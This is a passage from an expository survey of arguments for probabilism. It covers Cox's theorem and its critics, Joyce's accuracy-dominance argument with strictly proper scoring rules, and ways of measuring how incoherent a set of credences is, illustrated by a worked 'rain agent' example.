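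Given any fixed information, these credences are additive. They violate only the ratio formula, which requires the last entry in the table to be 3/5 × 5/19 = 3/19. If the agent knows that the true case is in the last group, a bookie can use de Finetti's called-off bets to make it lose δ/19 dollars for certain. The betting argument therefore rules out a finite set of credences that Cox's assumptions allow. The violation is small, though, since every credence is within δ of a probability. Halpern conjectures that any function satisfying the assumptions is in some sense close to a rescaled probability function.

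In *Cox's Theorem Revisited*, Halpern accepts Paul Snow's correction that Cox explicitly assumed in 1946 that the associativity equation holds for all numbers. The counterexample therefore refutes several later versions of the theorem but not Cox's own. Halpern thinks this assumption makes Cox's argument less convincing. Any associative F with continuous second derivatives is equivalent to multiplication after a change of scale, so assuming associativity everywhere assumes much of the conclusion. Cox also needed the two equations for S to hold for all numbers, and Halpern finds it hard to see the second one as a natural requirement.

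### Repairs and finite reasoners

Jeff Paris stated the missing assumption in a rigorous proof in 1994. He assumed that for any three numbers between 0 and 1, there is a chain of propositions whose plausibilities come as close to those numbers as we like. The associativity equation then holds for triples arbitrarily close to any given triple, and the continuity of F extends it to every triple. But the assumption requires infinitely many propositions, and Halpern reports that Paris did not find it very appealing either.

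In *Cox's Theorem and the Jaynesian Interpretation of Probability*, Terenin and Draper (2015) complain that most correct proofs of the theorem are too restricted to cover a roll of two fair dice. One way to cover such cases is to add many irrelevant propositions about coin tosses, much as Savage did. As Halpern says, the agent must then have opinions about events that nobody was interested in. Another way is to require the same F and S for every subject. Each subject can then be finite, as long as together they provide enough different plausibilities.

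Van Horn defends a version of the second approach, arguing that a logic of plausible reasoning should apply to every subject, as ordinary logic does, and should therefore be able to handle three unrelated propositions with almost any plausibilities. Even a single proposition can have infinitely many plausibilities, depending on what we know. For example, the plausibility that a radioactive atom will decay within an hour depends on the isotope's half-life, which could be anything before we measure it.

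This defends the assumption well for a general set of rules, but less well for an actual reasoner. Halpern points out that all these versions exclude degrees of belief that take only finitely many values. Van Horn replies that Halpern does not say why anyone would want such a notion of belief. But finite reasoners may have no choice, since a person can distinguish only so many levels of confidence and a computer stores numbers to limited precision. Such a reasoner could treat probability as an ideal to approximate, but Cox's theorem does not show that its actual credences, taken alone, must be a rescaled probability function.

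Stefan Arnborg and Gunnar Sjödin found a version for finite domains. As Van Horn describes it, they replace the assumption about negation with one about "or": if A and B are incompatible, the plausibility of "A or B" is a strictly increasing function of their separate plausibilities. Instead of assuming that plausibilities are dense, they assume, roughly, that we can split a case into finer ones without adding information about the original question or changing the existing plausibilities, and that some pieces of information are independent. This is easier to accept than an infinite domain, but it again depends on how the reasoner would treat distinctions it has not yet made.

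Others have tried to remove the technical conditions. *The Cox Theorem* objects that neither Cox nor Jaynes justified the assumption that F is differentiable "except by hand waving", and gives axioms that let the proof work without considering continuity or associativity. Terenin and Draper's version also yields countable additivity, which the usual versions do not.

### Why a single number?

Cox's first assumption, that plausibility is a single number, is the most controversial, according to Van Horn. It implies that for any two propositions, even one about tomorrow's weather and one about ancient history, either one is more plausible than the other or they are equally plausible.

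The statistician Glenn Shafer rejected this assumption in a 1976 book on belief functions. Shafer holds that a degree of belief in A leaves out how far one doubts A, which is the degree of belief in "not A". Someone with little evidence could believe in rain to degree 0.3 and in no rain to degree 0.2, leaving 0.5 uncommitted. With no evidence, both degrees would be 0. The plausibility of "not A" is then no longer a function of that of A, so Cox's assumption about negation fails as well. (Imprecise credences also separate ignorance from an even chance.)

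In Shafer's example, most of us know nothing about whether there is life around the star Sirius. If we represent ignorance by equal probabilities, life and no life each get ½. If we instead list life, planets without life, and no planets, life gets ⅓, although we have learned nothing. With belief functions, we can give zero belief to each possibility on either list.

Van Horn replies that the two lists reflect different information, because the second reveals that we know life requires planets. This isn't quite convincing, since someone could know that and still start with the first list. A better reply is that the inconsistency comes from the rule that ignorance means assigning equal probabilities, which is not among Cox's assumptions. But it doesn't explain how a single number could distinguish ignorance from good evidence for an even chance. Van Horn also argues that one number is simpler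 than two and works with the principle of maximizing expected utility. These are practical advantages, and someone who thinks belief has two dimensions need not be persuaded by them. Philippe Smets has given a different set of requirements that lead to belief functions instead of probabilities.

Cox may not have insisted on a single probability function. In the mailing-list post *counterexample to cox*, Snow (1999) complained that later writers had misread Cox as requiring one. Van Horn answered, in a message quoted by Halpern, that ideas "must stand or fall on their own merits". Van Horn (2017) later proved a new theorem from four requirements, each preserving a property of classical logic. According to a comment quoted in the blog post *probability theory does not extend logic*, this theorem derives the single number instead of assuming it. That would answer Shafer only if someone who starts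 with two numbers could accept the four requirements.

### Why classical logic?

The proof also relies on classical logic, in which "A or not A" is always true and "not not A" is equivalent to A. The equation S(S(x)) = x uses that equivalence. Colyvan (2004) argues in *The philosophical significance of Cox's theorem* that, because of these logical assumptions, the theorem does not show that probability is the only acceptable way to represent uncertainty.

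Colyvan doubts classical logic mainly because of vague words. If Jim is five feet eleven, "Jim is tall" may be neither clearly true nor clearly false, even if we know his exact height. The blog post *Being Vague about Risk Assessment* quotes a 2008 paper in which Colyvan argues that classical logic cannot be adequately defended for subjects with vague predicates. If he is right, uncertainty about those subjects requires something other than standard probability.

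Van Horn limits the theorem to statements that are either true or false, such as "Jim is over six feet tall". We can replace a vague statement with a precise one, such as "Mary said that Jim is tall". This protects the theorem but narrows its scope, since what Mary said may not be what we wanted to know. The substitution is easier for rain, because we can define a rainy day by the amount of water in a gauge.

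Giving up classical logic does not mean giving up probability altogether. Weatherson, in *Classical to Intuitionistic Probability*, states axioms for probability that can be combined with different logics. One of them is

P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

In intuitionistic logic, "A or not A" is not a logical truth, although "A and not A" is still a contradiction and so has probability 0. The probabilities of A and "not A" therefore sum to the probability of "A or not A", which can be less than 1. (As the blog post *Limits of Bayesianism* points out, Kolmogorov helped formalize this logic as well as probability.)

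Shafer's theory and intuitionistic probability both allow the agent's credences in rain and no rain to sum to less than 1, but not to more, so neither permits credences of 0.6 and 0.5. The agent would need a logic in which a drizzle can be both rain and not rain. A credence of 0.1 in that overlap would then satisfy Weatherson's equation, since 0.6 + 0.5 = 1 + 0.1.

### Probability as logic

Jaynes made Cox's theorem the foundation of an approach to statistics. In *The Quantitative Rules*, Jaynes (1994) starts by requiring a reasoning robot to represent plausibility by real numbers, agree qualitatively with common sense, and be consistent. Jaynes called the result "probability theory as extended logic" and held that its rules are the only consistent ones for inference of any kind. That claim is too strong if Shafer's or Colyvan's objections succeed. Within its assumptions, the theorem is still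 a reply to statisticians who think that probability applies only to frequencies, because Cox gets the same rules without mentioning frequencies.

In *Quantifying Rational Belief*, Caticha (2009) responds to critics of Cox by deriving the sum and product rules in another way. Caticha finds that they are the only rules by which numbers can consistently represent the operations "and" and "or", again up to a change of scale.

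Cox's rules do not determine how plausible rain is to begin with. Jaynes wanted an agent's information to determine this too, so he used separate principles. One is that restating a problem without changing what we know should not change the probabilities. Van Horn notes that this principle sometimes permits several answers and sometimes none.

Howson also regards probability as a kind of logic, but a more modest one. He saw Cox as looking, like a physicist, for principles that hold on any scale of measurement. In *Logic with numbers*, Howson (2007) returns to the idea of fair odds and defines consistency and consequence for them much as in deductive logic. On his view, the probability axioms do not determine which probabilities we should start from, just as deductive logic does not determine which premises we should believe.

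## The accuracy argument: Joyce's theorem and its successors

Cox's argument doesn't rely on bets or preferences, but it leaves the scale of belief open. The philosopher James Joyce fixed the scale by comparing credences with truth values. In *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism* (1998), he set out to show that for every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is closer to the truth in every possible case. The coherent set then *accuracy-dominates* the incoherent one. An incoherent agent can still happen to be more accurate than a particular coherent agent, but its credences are further from the truth than they need to be.

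### Accuracy as an aim

Like other critics of the Dutch book argument, Joyce wanted a reason to be coherent that concerns the beliefs themselves. Ralph Kennedy and Charles Chihara had complained in 1979 that being bound to lose money by betting on one's beliefs "just isn't epistemologically relevant to the truth of those beliefs". Joyce replaced the aim of avoiding a sure loss with the aim of holding credences that are, in one's best judgment, likely to be at least as accurate overall as any alternative.

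A credence can be more or less accurate. Joyce explains this with Richard Jeffrey's distinction between guesses and estimates. A guess is either right or wrong, so if you guess that a baseball player will get two hits, you are as wrong if he gets three as if he gets ten. An estimate is better the closer it is to the actual number, so 3.27 hits can be a good estimate even though nobody gets 3.27 hits. Joyce treats a credence as an estimate of a truth value.

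Joyce's assumption that credences estimate truth values lets his argument rule out credences that Cox's theorem allows. Zynda's agent, with credences of 0.36 in rain and 0.16 in no rain, satisfies Cox's rules on a squared scale. But credences of 0.6 and 0.4 would be more accurate estimates whether or not it rains. Their Brier score would be 0.32 if it rains and 0.72 if it doesn't, compared with about 0.44 and 0.84 for the agent's credences. The agent could reply that its numbers were never meant as estimates, so anyone who rejects Joyce's account of credence can resist the argument here.

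### The rain agent's penalty

The agent with credences of 0.6 in rain and 0.5 in no rain can also lower its Brier score whatever the weather:

| Credences in rain and no rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.4² + 0.5² = 0.41 | 0.6² + 0.5² = 0.61 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

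Moving to 0.55 and 0.45 lowers the penalty by 0.005 in both cases. The more obvious repair, keeping 0.6 and lowering the other credence to 0.4, lowers the penalty a lot if it rains but raises it if it doesn't. Among coherent pairs, only those with a credence in rain between about 0.547 and 0.552 lower the penalty in both cases.

De Finetti had already proved the general result for squared distance, and Joyce describes a game that de Finetti and Savage based on it. A player who cares only about money receives a dollar and names a number for each of several propositions. Once the truth is known, the player pays back the average squared distance between those numbers and the truth values. A player who names 0.6 for a proposition and 0.2 for its negation pays 10 cents if the proposition is true and 50 cents if it is false. Naming 0.7 and 0.3 would have saved a cent either way.

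### The proof by projection

The proof uses the same picture as the betting theorem, in which each possible case is a point w and the coherent credences are the weighted averages of these points. Let c again be an incoherent set of credences and c* the nearest coherent set.

The lines from c* to c and from c* to any case w meet at a right angle or a wider one, because otherwise, as in the betting proof, some coherent point would be closer to c than c* is. So by Pythagoras's theorem, adjusted for angles wider than a right angle,

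|w − c|² ≥ |w − c*|² + |c* − c|².

The left side is the Brier score of c in case w, and the first term on the right is the score of c*. Moving from c to c* therefore lowers the score in every case by at least the squared distance between them. For the rain agent, this squared distance is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. The same number appeared in the betting proof as a sure loss of half a cent, because the bookie's stakes there were c − c*.

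Conversely, nothing dominates a coherent set of credences c. Let b be any other set of credences. In case w, b's score minus c's is |w − b|² − |w − c|². The |w|² terms cancel, which leaves an expression linear in w plus a constant, so the weighted average of this difference over the cases equals its value at the weighted average of the cases. Because c is coherent, we can choose weights that make this average case c, where the difference is |c − b|², which is positive. So b does worse than c in at least one case and can't dominate it.

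### Joyce's conditions

Why should we use squared distance? De Finetti could choose any penalty he liked, because a miser wants to minimize whatever penalty there is. But an agent that cares about truth has no reason to minimize a number unless it measures inaccuracy. Joyce therefore looked for conditions that any reasonable measure must meet:

- *Structure.* Inaccuracy is never negative, changes continuously with the credences, and grows without limit as a credence moves ever further from the truth value.
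- *Extensionality.* It depends only on the credences and the truth values.
- *Dominance.* If two sets of credences differ on a single proposition, the set that is closer to that proposition's truth value is more accurate.
- *Normality.* If the distances between credences and truth values are the same in two cases, so is the inaccuracy.
- *Weak Convexity.* If two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is more accurate than either.
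- *Symmetry.* If two sets are equally inaccurate, going some fraction of the way from the first to the second has the same effect on accuracy as going that fraction of the way from the second to the first.

Joyce proved that on any measure satisfying all six, some coherent set of credences dominates each incoherent one.

The third condition rules out calibration as a measure of accuracy. Suppose two of four propositions are true. Credences of ½ in all four are perfectly calibrated. Credences of 1 in both truths, and of 0.1 and 0 in the two falsehoods, are closer to every truth value but slightly miscalibrated, because the only proposition given 0.1 is false.

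Maher, in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, argued that the last two of the six conditions are implausible and that the theorem fails without them. Joyce had defended one of them, Weak Convexity, by saying that if a change in credences doesn't improve accuracy, making the same change again shouldn't improve it either. Maher found, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* explains, that this reason excludes measures on which accuracy gets worse and then recovers, but not measures on which it stays the same throughout.

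### Absolute distance

One such measure is absolute distance, the sum of the absolute differences between credences and truth values. The rain agent scores 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 if it rains and 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 if it doesn't. The coherent credences 0.55 and 0.45 also score 0.9 and 1.1, so switching to them wouldn't make the agent more accurate. For any pair of credences in rain and no rain, the scores in the two cases sum to 2, so no pair dominates another.

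With three options, absolute distance favors incoherence. Suppose exactly one of three propositions is true, and compare credences of ⅓ in each with credences of 0 in each:

| Credences | Absolute distance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ | ⅔ + ⅓ + ⅓ = 4/3 | 4/9 + 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/3 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 |

The scores are the same whichever proposition is true. Absolute distance therefore gives a better score in every case to an agent that is certain each proposition is false, despite knowing that one is true, than to an agent that divides its confidence equally. Anyone who uses the dominance argument needs a reason to reject this measure.

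Maher thought absolute distance was a natural measure, and pointed out that teachers effectively use it when they average grades. Joyce answers in *Accuracy and Coherence* that archers use targets with round rings, not square ones, because an error counts the same in every direction. Both measures can seem natural, so this doesn't settle the matter. Joyce's better reply is that credences of 1/6 in each face of a fair die are obviously reasonable, yet absolute distance ranks them as less accurate than credences of 0 in every face. Joyce also concedes in this later paper that the 1998 conditions were not all well justified and were stronger than necessary.

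### Strictly proper scoring rules

Later versions of the argument replace most of Joyce's conditions with a single one. A scoring rule gives a penalty s(1, x) for credence x in a truth and s(0, x) for credence x in a falsehood. It is strictly proper if, for every p from 0 to 1, the expected penalty

p × s(1, x) + (1 − p) × s(0, x)

is lowest at x = p and nowhere else. An agent with credence p then expects every other credence to do worse.

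*Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) illustrates this with a credence of 0.6. Under squared distance, the expected penalty for honestly reporting 0.6 is 0.24, lower than the 0.2425 for reporting 0.65. Under absolute distance, the expected penalties are 0.48 and 0.47, so exaggerating the credence lowers the penalty.

They proved both directions of de Finetti's result for every continuous, strictly proper rule whose total penalty is the sum of the penalties for the separate propositions. For any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set has a lower penalty in every case. For a coherent set, no other set does at least as well in every case. The list of propositions must be finite, but it need not include every combination of them.

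The proof generalizes the idea of squared distance. Let G(x) = −x × s(1, x) − (1 − x) × s(0, x), which is the expected penalty of an honest agent with the sign reversed. Strict propriety makes the graph of G curve upward. If t is the truth value, the penalty for credence x is the gap at t between this curve and its tangent at x,

d(t, x) = G(t) − G(x) − G′(x)(t − x),

plus the penalty for a perfect credence, which is usually zero. For squared distance, G(x) = x² − x and the gap is (t − x)². Added up over the propositions, these gaps are called a *Bregman divergence*. They need not be symmetrical as distances are, but there is still a unique closest coherent set c*, and it satisfies

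d(w, c*) ≤ d(w, c) − d(c*, c)

for every case w. The last term is positive, so c* again has a lower penalty than c whatever happens.

Others have since weakened the premises. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (Pruss 2021) reports that the result also holds for continuous rules that don't add up penalties proposition by proposition. Pruss replaces continuity with a weaker condition and proves that this condition cannot be weakened further. Strict propriety remains the premise that needs defending.

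### Does strict propriety presuppose probabilism?

Meteorologists and economists want strictly proper rules because they encourage forecasters to report what they believe, but this doesn't show that such rules measure accuracy. Joyce, adapting an argument of Allan Gibbard's, gives a reason to think they do. If your credences lead you to expect that some other credences are more accurate, you have a reason not to rely on your own. Joyce compares this to believing "X, but I don't believe X". A measure of accuracy should therefore not put people in that position when their credences are clearly reasonable, as those about the fair die are.

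This covers only a few obviously reasonable credences, but strict propriety concerns all coherent ones, so Joyce extends the argument with objective chances. For any coherent set of credences, someone could learn that those numbers are the chances and learn nothing else relevant. Those credences would then be the only rational ones to have. But if the person expected some other set to be at least as accurate, they could rationally switch to it.

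Hájek objects that some propositions don't seem to have chances. We can have credences about ethics, mathematics or the chances themselves, and it isn't clear that any chance function covers these. The encyclopedia also gives a second objection, that the argument proves too much. Suppose a mischievous god convinces someone that an incoherent set of credences is the uniquely rational response to their evidence. If learning this made it rational to adopt those credences, the same reasoning would protect the credences from being dominated. Replying that such testimony counts only when the credences are coherent would assume probabilism.

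One way to avoid this is to start from weaker assumptions. Joyce proves a theorem for a list of propositions of which exactly one is true. The accuracy measure must be finite and continuous, and moving credences toward the truth must always improve the score. No set of credences may do at least as well as a different, coherent set in every case. It follows that for every incoherent set, some coherent set dominates it. The last condition requires only that the measure never rule out a coherent set before any evidence is in, and doesn't directly state that incoherence is a fault.

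Still, the condition protects only coherent credences. Someone who thinks that 0.6 and 0.5 are sometimes the right credences in rain and no rain could demand the same protection for them, but the theorem shows that no measure of this kind can provide it. So the argument begins with a preference for coherent credences. The preference is modest, because the fair die is a clear case, even for a skeptic, in which coherent credences are right, and it is hard to think of an equally clear case for incoherent ones.

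Robert Williams and Richard Pettigrew justify strict propriety differently, drawing on Ramsey's remark about toadstools. They hold that if an agent must have the same credence in every proposition on a list, the most accurate credence is the proportion of those propositions that are true. If penalties are also continuous and added up across propositions, the rules that meet this condition are exactly the continuous, strictly proper ones. Absolute distance fails the condition because, when one of three propositions is true, it makes 0 the most accurate shared credence instead of ⅓. But the condition already implies that, for an agent equally confident in rain and no rain, a credence of ½ in each is more accurate than 0.45 whether or not it rains. Anyone who thinks it reasonable to have credences of 0.45 in both would therefore reject the condition.

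### When measures recommend different improvements

There are many strictly proper rules, and they may disagree about how to improve an incoherent set of credences. Joyce mentions one that charges 1 − x for credence x in a truth. For credence x in a falsehood, it charges −x − ln(1 − x), ignoring a constant. Here is how the rain agent fares under this rule and under the Brier score:

| Credences | Brier, rain | Brier, dry | Second rule, rain | Second rule, dry |
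|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.410 | 0.610 | 0.593 | 0.816 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 | 0.598 | 0.799 |
| 0.555 and 0.445 | 0.396 | 0.616 | 0.589 | 0.810 |

Under the second rule, the pair 0.55 and 0.45 no longer dominates the agent's credences, because it scores slightly worse if it rains. The pair 0.555 and 0.445 dominates them under the second rule but not under the Brier score. No coherent pair beats the agent's credences in both cases under both rules.

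In unpublished work, Aaron Bronfman objected that if several measures of accuracy are equally legitimate, and any coherent replacement risks being worse by one of them, an incoherent agent may be entitled to keep its current degrees of belief. Joyce compares the agent to a Bostonian who hears of two theories of the good life. One ranks Sydney above Boston and Coober Pedy below it, while the other ranks Coober Pedy above Boston and Sydney below it. Both theories rank some Australian city above Boston, but it doesn't follow that the Bostonian should move to Australia.

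Joyce replies that an incoherent agent is still in a worse position than a coherent one, because it knows that by every reasonable measure some alternative is sure to be better. This seems right, although it identifies a fault without saying how to repair it. (The rain agent could safely take a small step. Credences of 0.59 and 0.489 beat its own in both cases under both rules, but they are still incoherent.)

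Joyce also suggests that only one measure is correct in any given context, even if we don't know which, and this would remove the objection. For questions of pure accuracy, Joyce favors the Brier score, partly because of a result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy. Murphy showed that if we group propositions by the credence they receive, the average Brier score is the sum of a term for miscalibration and a term for how far each group mixes truths with falsehoods.

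### Evidence against the better credences

Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson argued in 2012 that evidence may forbid all the credences that dominate an agent's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) gives their example of a trick coin with a 0.7 chance of landing heads. An agent has credence 0.7 in heads, which matches this evidence, and 0.6 in tails.

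Under the Brier score, every set of credences that dominates this one gives heads something other than 0.7. If the agent keeps 0.7 for heads and changes only its credence in tails, that credence moves closer to the truth in one case and further from it in the other. Lowering it to 0.3, for instance, improves the score from 0.45 to 0.18 if the coin lands heads, but worsens it from 0.65 to 0.98 if it lands tails. So the agent cannot get a guaranteed gain in accuracy without going against its evidence about heads.

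The agent's evidence also covers tails, since a coin with a 0.7 chance of heads has a 0.3 chance of tails. This is a good criticism of the agent, but it depends on a rule about matching credences to chances, not on accuracy dominance.

Another reply applies the dominance argument only to the credences an agent starts with, before it has any evidence that could forbid moving to a dominating set. Separate accuracy arguments support updating by conditionalization, and an agent that starts with coherent credences and updates this way will stay coherent. This answers the objection for such an agent, but it doesn't show what is wrong with credences of 0.7 and 0.6 in an agent that arrived at them in some other way.

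### Credences that affect the truth

Dominance reasoning also assumes that adopting a credence doesn't change what is true. In a kind of example that Michael Caie discussed in 2013, a proposition S is true exactly when the agent's credence in S is below 0.5. If the agent has credence 0.5 in S, then S is false, so the agent can safely have credence 1 in "not S". These credences are incoherent, but their Brier score is 0.5² + 0² = 0.25, which is better than the 0.5 a coherent agent gets at best, with credence 0.5 in both S and "not S".

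The theorem still holds here. Credences of 0.25 in S and 0.75 in "not S" have a lower penalty than 0.5 and 1, both if S is true (1.125 against 1.25) and if S is false (0.125 against 0.25). But if the agent adopts the credences with the lower penalty, its credence in S falls below 0.5, so S becomes true and its actual penalty rises from 0.25 to 1.125.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Joyce and Pettigrew accept that dominance reasoning, and with it probabilism, doesn't apply when credences influence the facts. Jason Konek and Benjamin Levinstein instead apply different principles to beliefs and actions, because a belief is supposed to fit the world and an action is supposed to change it. On their view, we should hold the truth values fixed when we compare credences. Caie takes cases where credences influence the facts as a reason to give up the accuracy argument altogether.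 Restricting the argument to other cases seems enough, since tomorrow's weather, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's credence in rain.

### Infinitely many propositions

All the theorems so far concern finite lists of propositions. Nielsen (2022), in *Accuracy and Probabilism in Infinite Domains*, considers this a serious limitation because scientists routinely use probability functions over infinitely many propositions, and de Finetti's betting argument already covers the infinite case.

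Strict propriety fails if there are infinitely many possible worlds and the agent has a credence in every set of them. There are then more probability functions than ways of assigning a penalty to each world, so any measure must give two different probability functions the same penalty in every world. An agent with one of them cannot expect the other to do worse.

Nielsen uses a weaker condition. A coherent agent must expect its credences to be more accurate than any incoherent ones, and at least as accurate as any other coherent ones. With a continuity condition and a limit on how inaccurate each probability function can be, both directions of the dominance theorem follow. But this condition treats coherent and incoherent credences differently by definition. Nielsen considers the objection that it has too much probabilism "baked in", but has no decisive answer. The objection is stronger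 here than against ordinary strict propriety, which requires a coherent agent to expect its credences to be more accurate than any others, coherent or not.

Another approach compares only finitely many scores at a time. In *Dominating countably many forecasts*, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2014) call an infinite collection of forecasts incoherent if, for some finite subset, rival forecasts would lower the total score by at least some fixed amount in every case. For a suitable class of strictly proper rules, they prove that this criterion is equivalent to de Finetti's betting criterion, which also allows only finitely many bets at once. Finite comparisons are enough to require finite additivity, since any violation involves only a few propositions.

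Jennifer Carr has investigated another problem, which arises when we compare finite lists of credences of different lengths. The rain agent could reduce its total Brier score to 0.25 by having credence 0.5 in rain and no opinion about "no rain". If we average the penalties instead of adding them, an agent does best by having opinions only about logical truths. The dominance argument avoids this problem by comparing credences in the same propositions, so it assumes that the agent's range of opinions is already settled.

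### Which cases count as possible

The theorem also depends on which cases we include. Suppose a drizzle can make both "rain" and "no rain" true. The rain agent's credences are then a weighted average of the cases (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and no other credences dominate them any longer.

Dethier, in *Accuracy, Probabilism, and the Insufficiency of the Alethic*, argues that we cannot decide which cases to include from a concern for truth alone. To get probabilism, we must leave out every case that violates classical logic and keep the rest. If we leave those cases out because they are impossible, we should leave out every other impossible case too. Many philosophers think it is impossible for whales not to be mammals, although people had to discover by observation that they are. On that view, the theorem would imply that anyone less than certain that whales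 are mammals is irrational, whatever their evidence. The betting argument had the same problem with the claim that water is H₂O.

Dethier concludes that we need a claim about evidence to separate the two kinds of impossibility, for example that no one needs evidence to rule out a contradiction. Joyce had hoped the argument would rest on accuracy alone. With this added claim it may still work, but it no longer does so on accuracy alone. It also gives no independent support to the demand that rational people be certain of every logical truth, because that demand is built into the choice of cases.

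Here too, Pettigrew proposes counting only the cases that are possible from the agent's own point of view, and Williams has a similar proposal. This weakens probabilism. A mathematician who hasn't ruled out either answer to a hard problem may have an intermediate credence in a logical truth, since no alternative is closer to the truth in every case the mathematician leaves open. The argument still applies to the rain agent if it is certain that exactly one of "rain" and "no rain" is true, because under the Brier score credences of 0.55 and 0.45 are more accurate than its own in both of the cases it considers possible.

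## Measuring how incoherent a set of credences is

Pettigrew and Williams accommodate the mathematician by counting more cases as possible. A more common approach keeps the usual cases and treats coherence as an ideal that real reasoners can only approximate. To use this approach, we need to measure how far a set of credences is from coherence.

### Logical omniscience

The certainty axiom requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth. If mathematical truths also hold in every possible case, it requires the same for every theorem, including those that nobody has proved. This is the problem of *logical omniscience*. For example, someone who hasn't calculated the 10³⁰th decimal digit of π might sensibly have credence 0.1 that it is a 7. But the only coherent credence is 1 if it is a 7 and 0 if it isn't.

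Savage asked how a theory of probability could represent someone who learns merely by thinking or computing. A coherent agent has nothing to learn that way. In *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019) propose using measures of incoherence as a guide to uncertainty about logic and mathematics. But agents may be unable to measure their own incoherence. A credence of 0.1 in the claim about π is 0.1 away from the coherent value if the digit isn't a 7 and 0.9 away if it is, so the agent has to calculate the digit to know how far off the credence is.

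Julia Staffel's book *Unsettled Thoughts* (2019) compares two logic students considering a logical truth that neither recognizes as one. The first has credence 0.5 in it and the second has credence 1. Staffel suggests that the evidence supports the second student's credence, but the student doesn't hold it rationally, while the first student rationally holds a credence that the evidence doesn't support. Jackson, in *Settling the Unsettled*, replies that this works only if everyone's evidence fully supports every logical truth, even those they could never work out with unlimited time, and is not convinced that it does. Even if Staffel is right, we still need to know how serious the first student's mistake is.

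### Checking for coherence

Once we have listed the possible cases, we can check a set of credences for coherence by looking for weights on the cases. The weights must be nonnegative and sum to 1, and each proposition's credence must equal the total weight of the cases where it is true. This is a *linear program*, a problem in which the constraints and any quantity to be maximized or minimized are linear. Computers can solve such problems in time polynomial in the number of cases and propositions.

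But the list of cases can be enormous, because each logically independent sentence doubles it. Ten sentences give 1,024 cases, and thirty give more than a billion. De Bona and Finger (2014), in *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic*, explain that the general problem, *probabilistic satisfiability*, is NP-complete. A method that solved every instance quickly could therefore be used to quickly solve any problem whose solutions are quick to check, and few computer scientists expect such a method to exist. The problem is hard partly because a credence of 1 in a long compound sentence is coherent only if some case makes the sentence true, and such a case can be very hard to find.

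Checking a solution is much easier than finding one. If m credences are coherent, some probability function agrees with all of them and gives positive weight to at most m + 1 cases, so anyone given those cases and their weights can verify that the credences are coherent. In practice, programs that add cases only as needed can handle thousands of credences.

Another approach is to check only a few related propositions at a time. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) considers bettors who can combine at most k propositions. For a fixed k, the time needed to check whether they can make a sure profit grows only polynomially with the number of propositions, but these bettors can miss violations. Suppose an agent has credence 0.5 in "rain and wind", 0.5 in "rain without wind" and 0.8 in rain. Any two of these credences are coherent, so a bettor with k = 2 finds no sure profit. All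 three together are incoherent, because the credence in rain should equal the sum of the other two, which is 1.

An experimenter can avoid the problem by first dividing the possibilities into a short list of cases and then asking about events made up of those cases, as Andrews (2026) suggests in *Revealed Rationality*. The experimenter then knows every logical relation between the questions.

### Guaranteed loss and distance

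Andrews also uses a linear program to measure the size of a violation. Let c be the agent's credences, w a possible case, and b the opponent's stakes, which are positive for tickets the opponent buys and negative for tickets the opponent sells. The opponent's profit is b · (w − c). The sure-loss measure is the largest profit that the opponent can guarantee with a total stake of at most 1:

L(c) = max over b of [min over w of b · (w − c)], where |b₁| + … + |bₙ| ≤ 1.

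Without a limit on the stakes, the opponent could make any incoherent agent's loss as large as they liked. By de Finetti's theorem, L(c) is zero exactly when c is coherent.

The Dutch book against the rain agent, whose credences are 0.6 and 0.5, used two $1 tickets. If each ticket pays 50 cents instead, the total stake is $1 and the guaranteed profit is 5 cents, so L(c) = 0.05. Equal stakes give the opponent the largest guaranteed profit here. With 60 cents on rain and 40 cents on no rain, the opponent would take in 56 cents but pay out 60 cents if it rained.

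We can also measure incoherence as the distance from c to the nearest coherent credences. There are several kinds of distance, and each corresponds to a sure loss under a different limit on the stakes:

| Distance | Nearest coherent credences | Value for the rain agent | Limit on stakes that gives the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest single change (Chebyshev) | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.05 | Stakes sum to at most 1 |
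| Straight line (Euclidean) | 0.55 and 0.45 | about 0.07 | Squares of stakes sum to at most 1 |
| Sum of changes (Manhattan) | Any coherent pair with 0.5 to 0.6 for rain | 0.10 | Each stake is at most 1 |

De Bona and Finger prove the equivalences in the first and last rows, and the one for Euclidean distance follows from the geometry of the betting theorem. To see why distance limits the loss, suppose we can make the credences coherent without changing any of them by more than d. At the coherent prices the opponent can't make a sure profit, and the agent's actual prices give the opponent at most d more per dollar staked, so the sure loss is at most d per dollar. Dragonevskiy gives a short proof that some set of bets always reaches this limit.

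Philosophers had developed the betting measures and computer scientists the distances, largely without knowing of each other's work. The equivalence gives the distances a practical meaning. It also makes two of the betting measures easy to compute, because the distances in the first and last rows of the table can be found by linear programming.

### What to divide the loss by

Limiting the total stake is one way to make losses comparable. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, also consider dividing the loss by the amount the agent could lose on the separate bets, or by the amount the opponent could lose on them. The choice can change which of two agents counts as more incoherent.

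Suppose one agent has credence 0.4 in each of two horses winning a two-horse race, and another has credence 0.05 in each of ten horses winning a ten-horse race. An opponent buys a $1 ticket on every horse. Schervish and colleagues' formulas give these results:

| | Two horses | Ten horses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's sure loss | $0.20 | $0.50 |
| Divided by total stakes ($2 and $10) | 0.10 | 0.05 |
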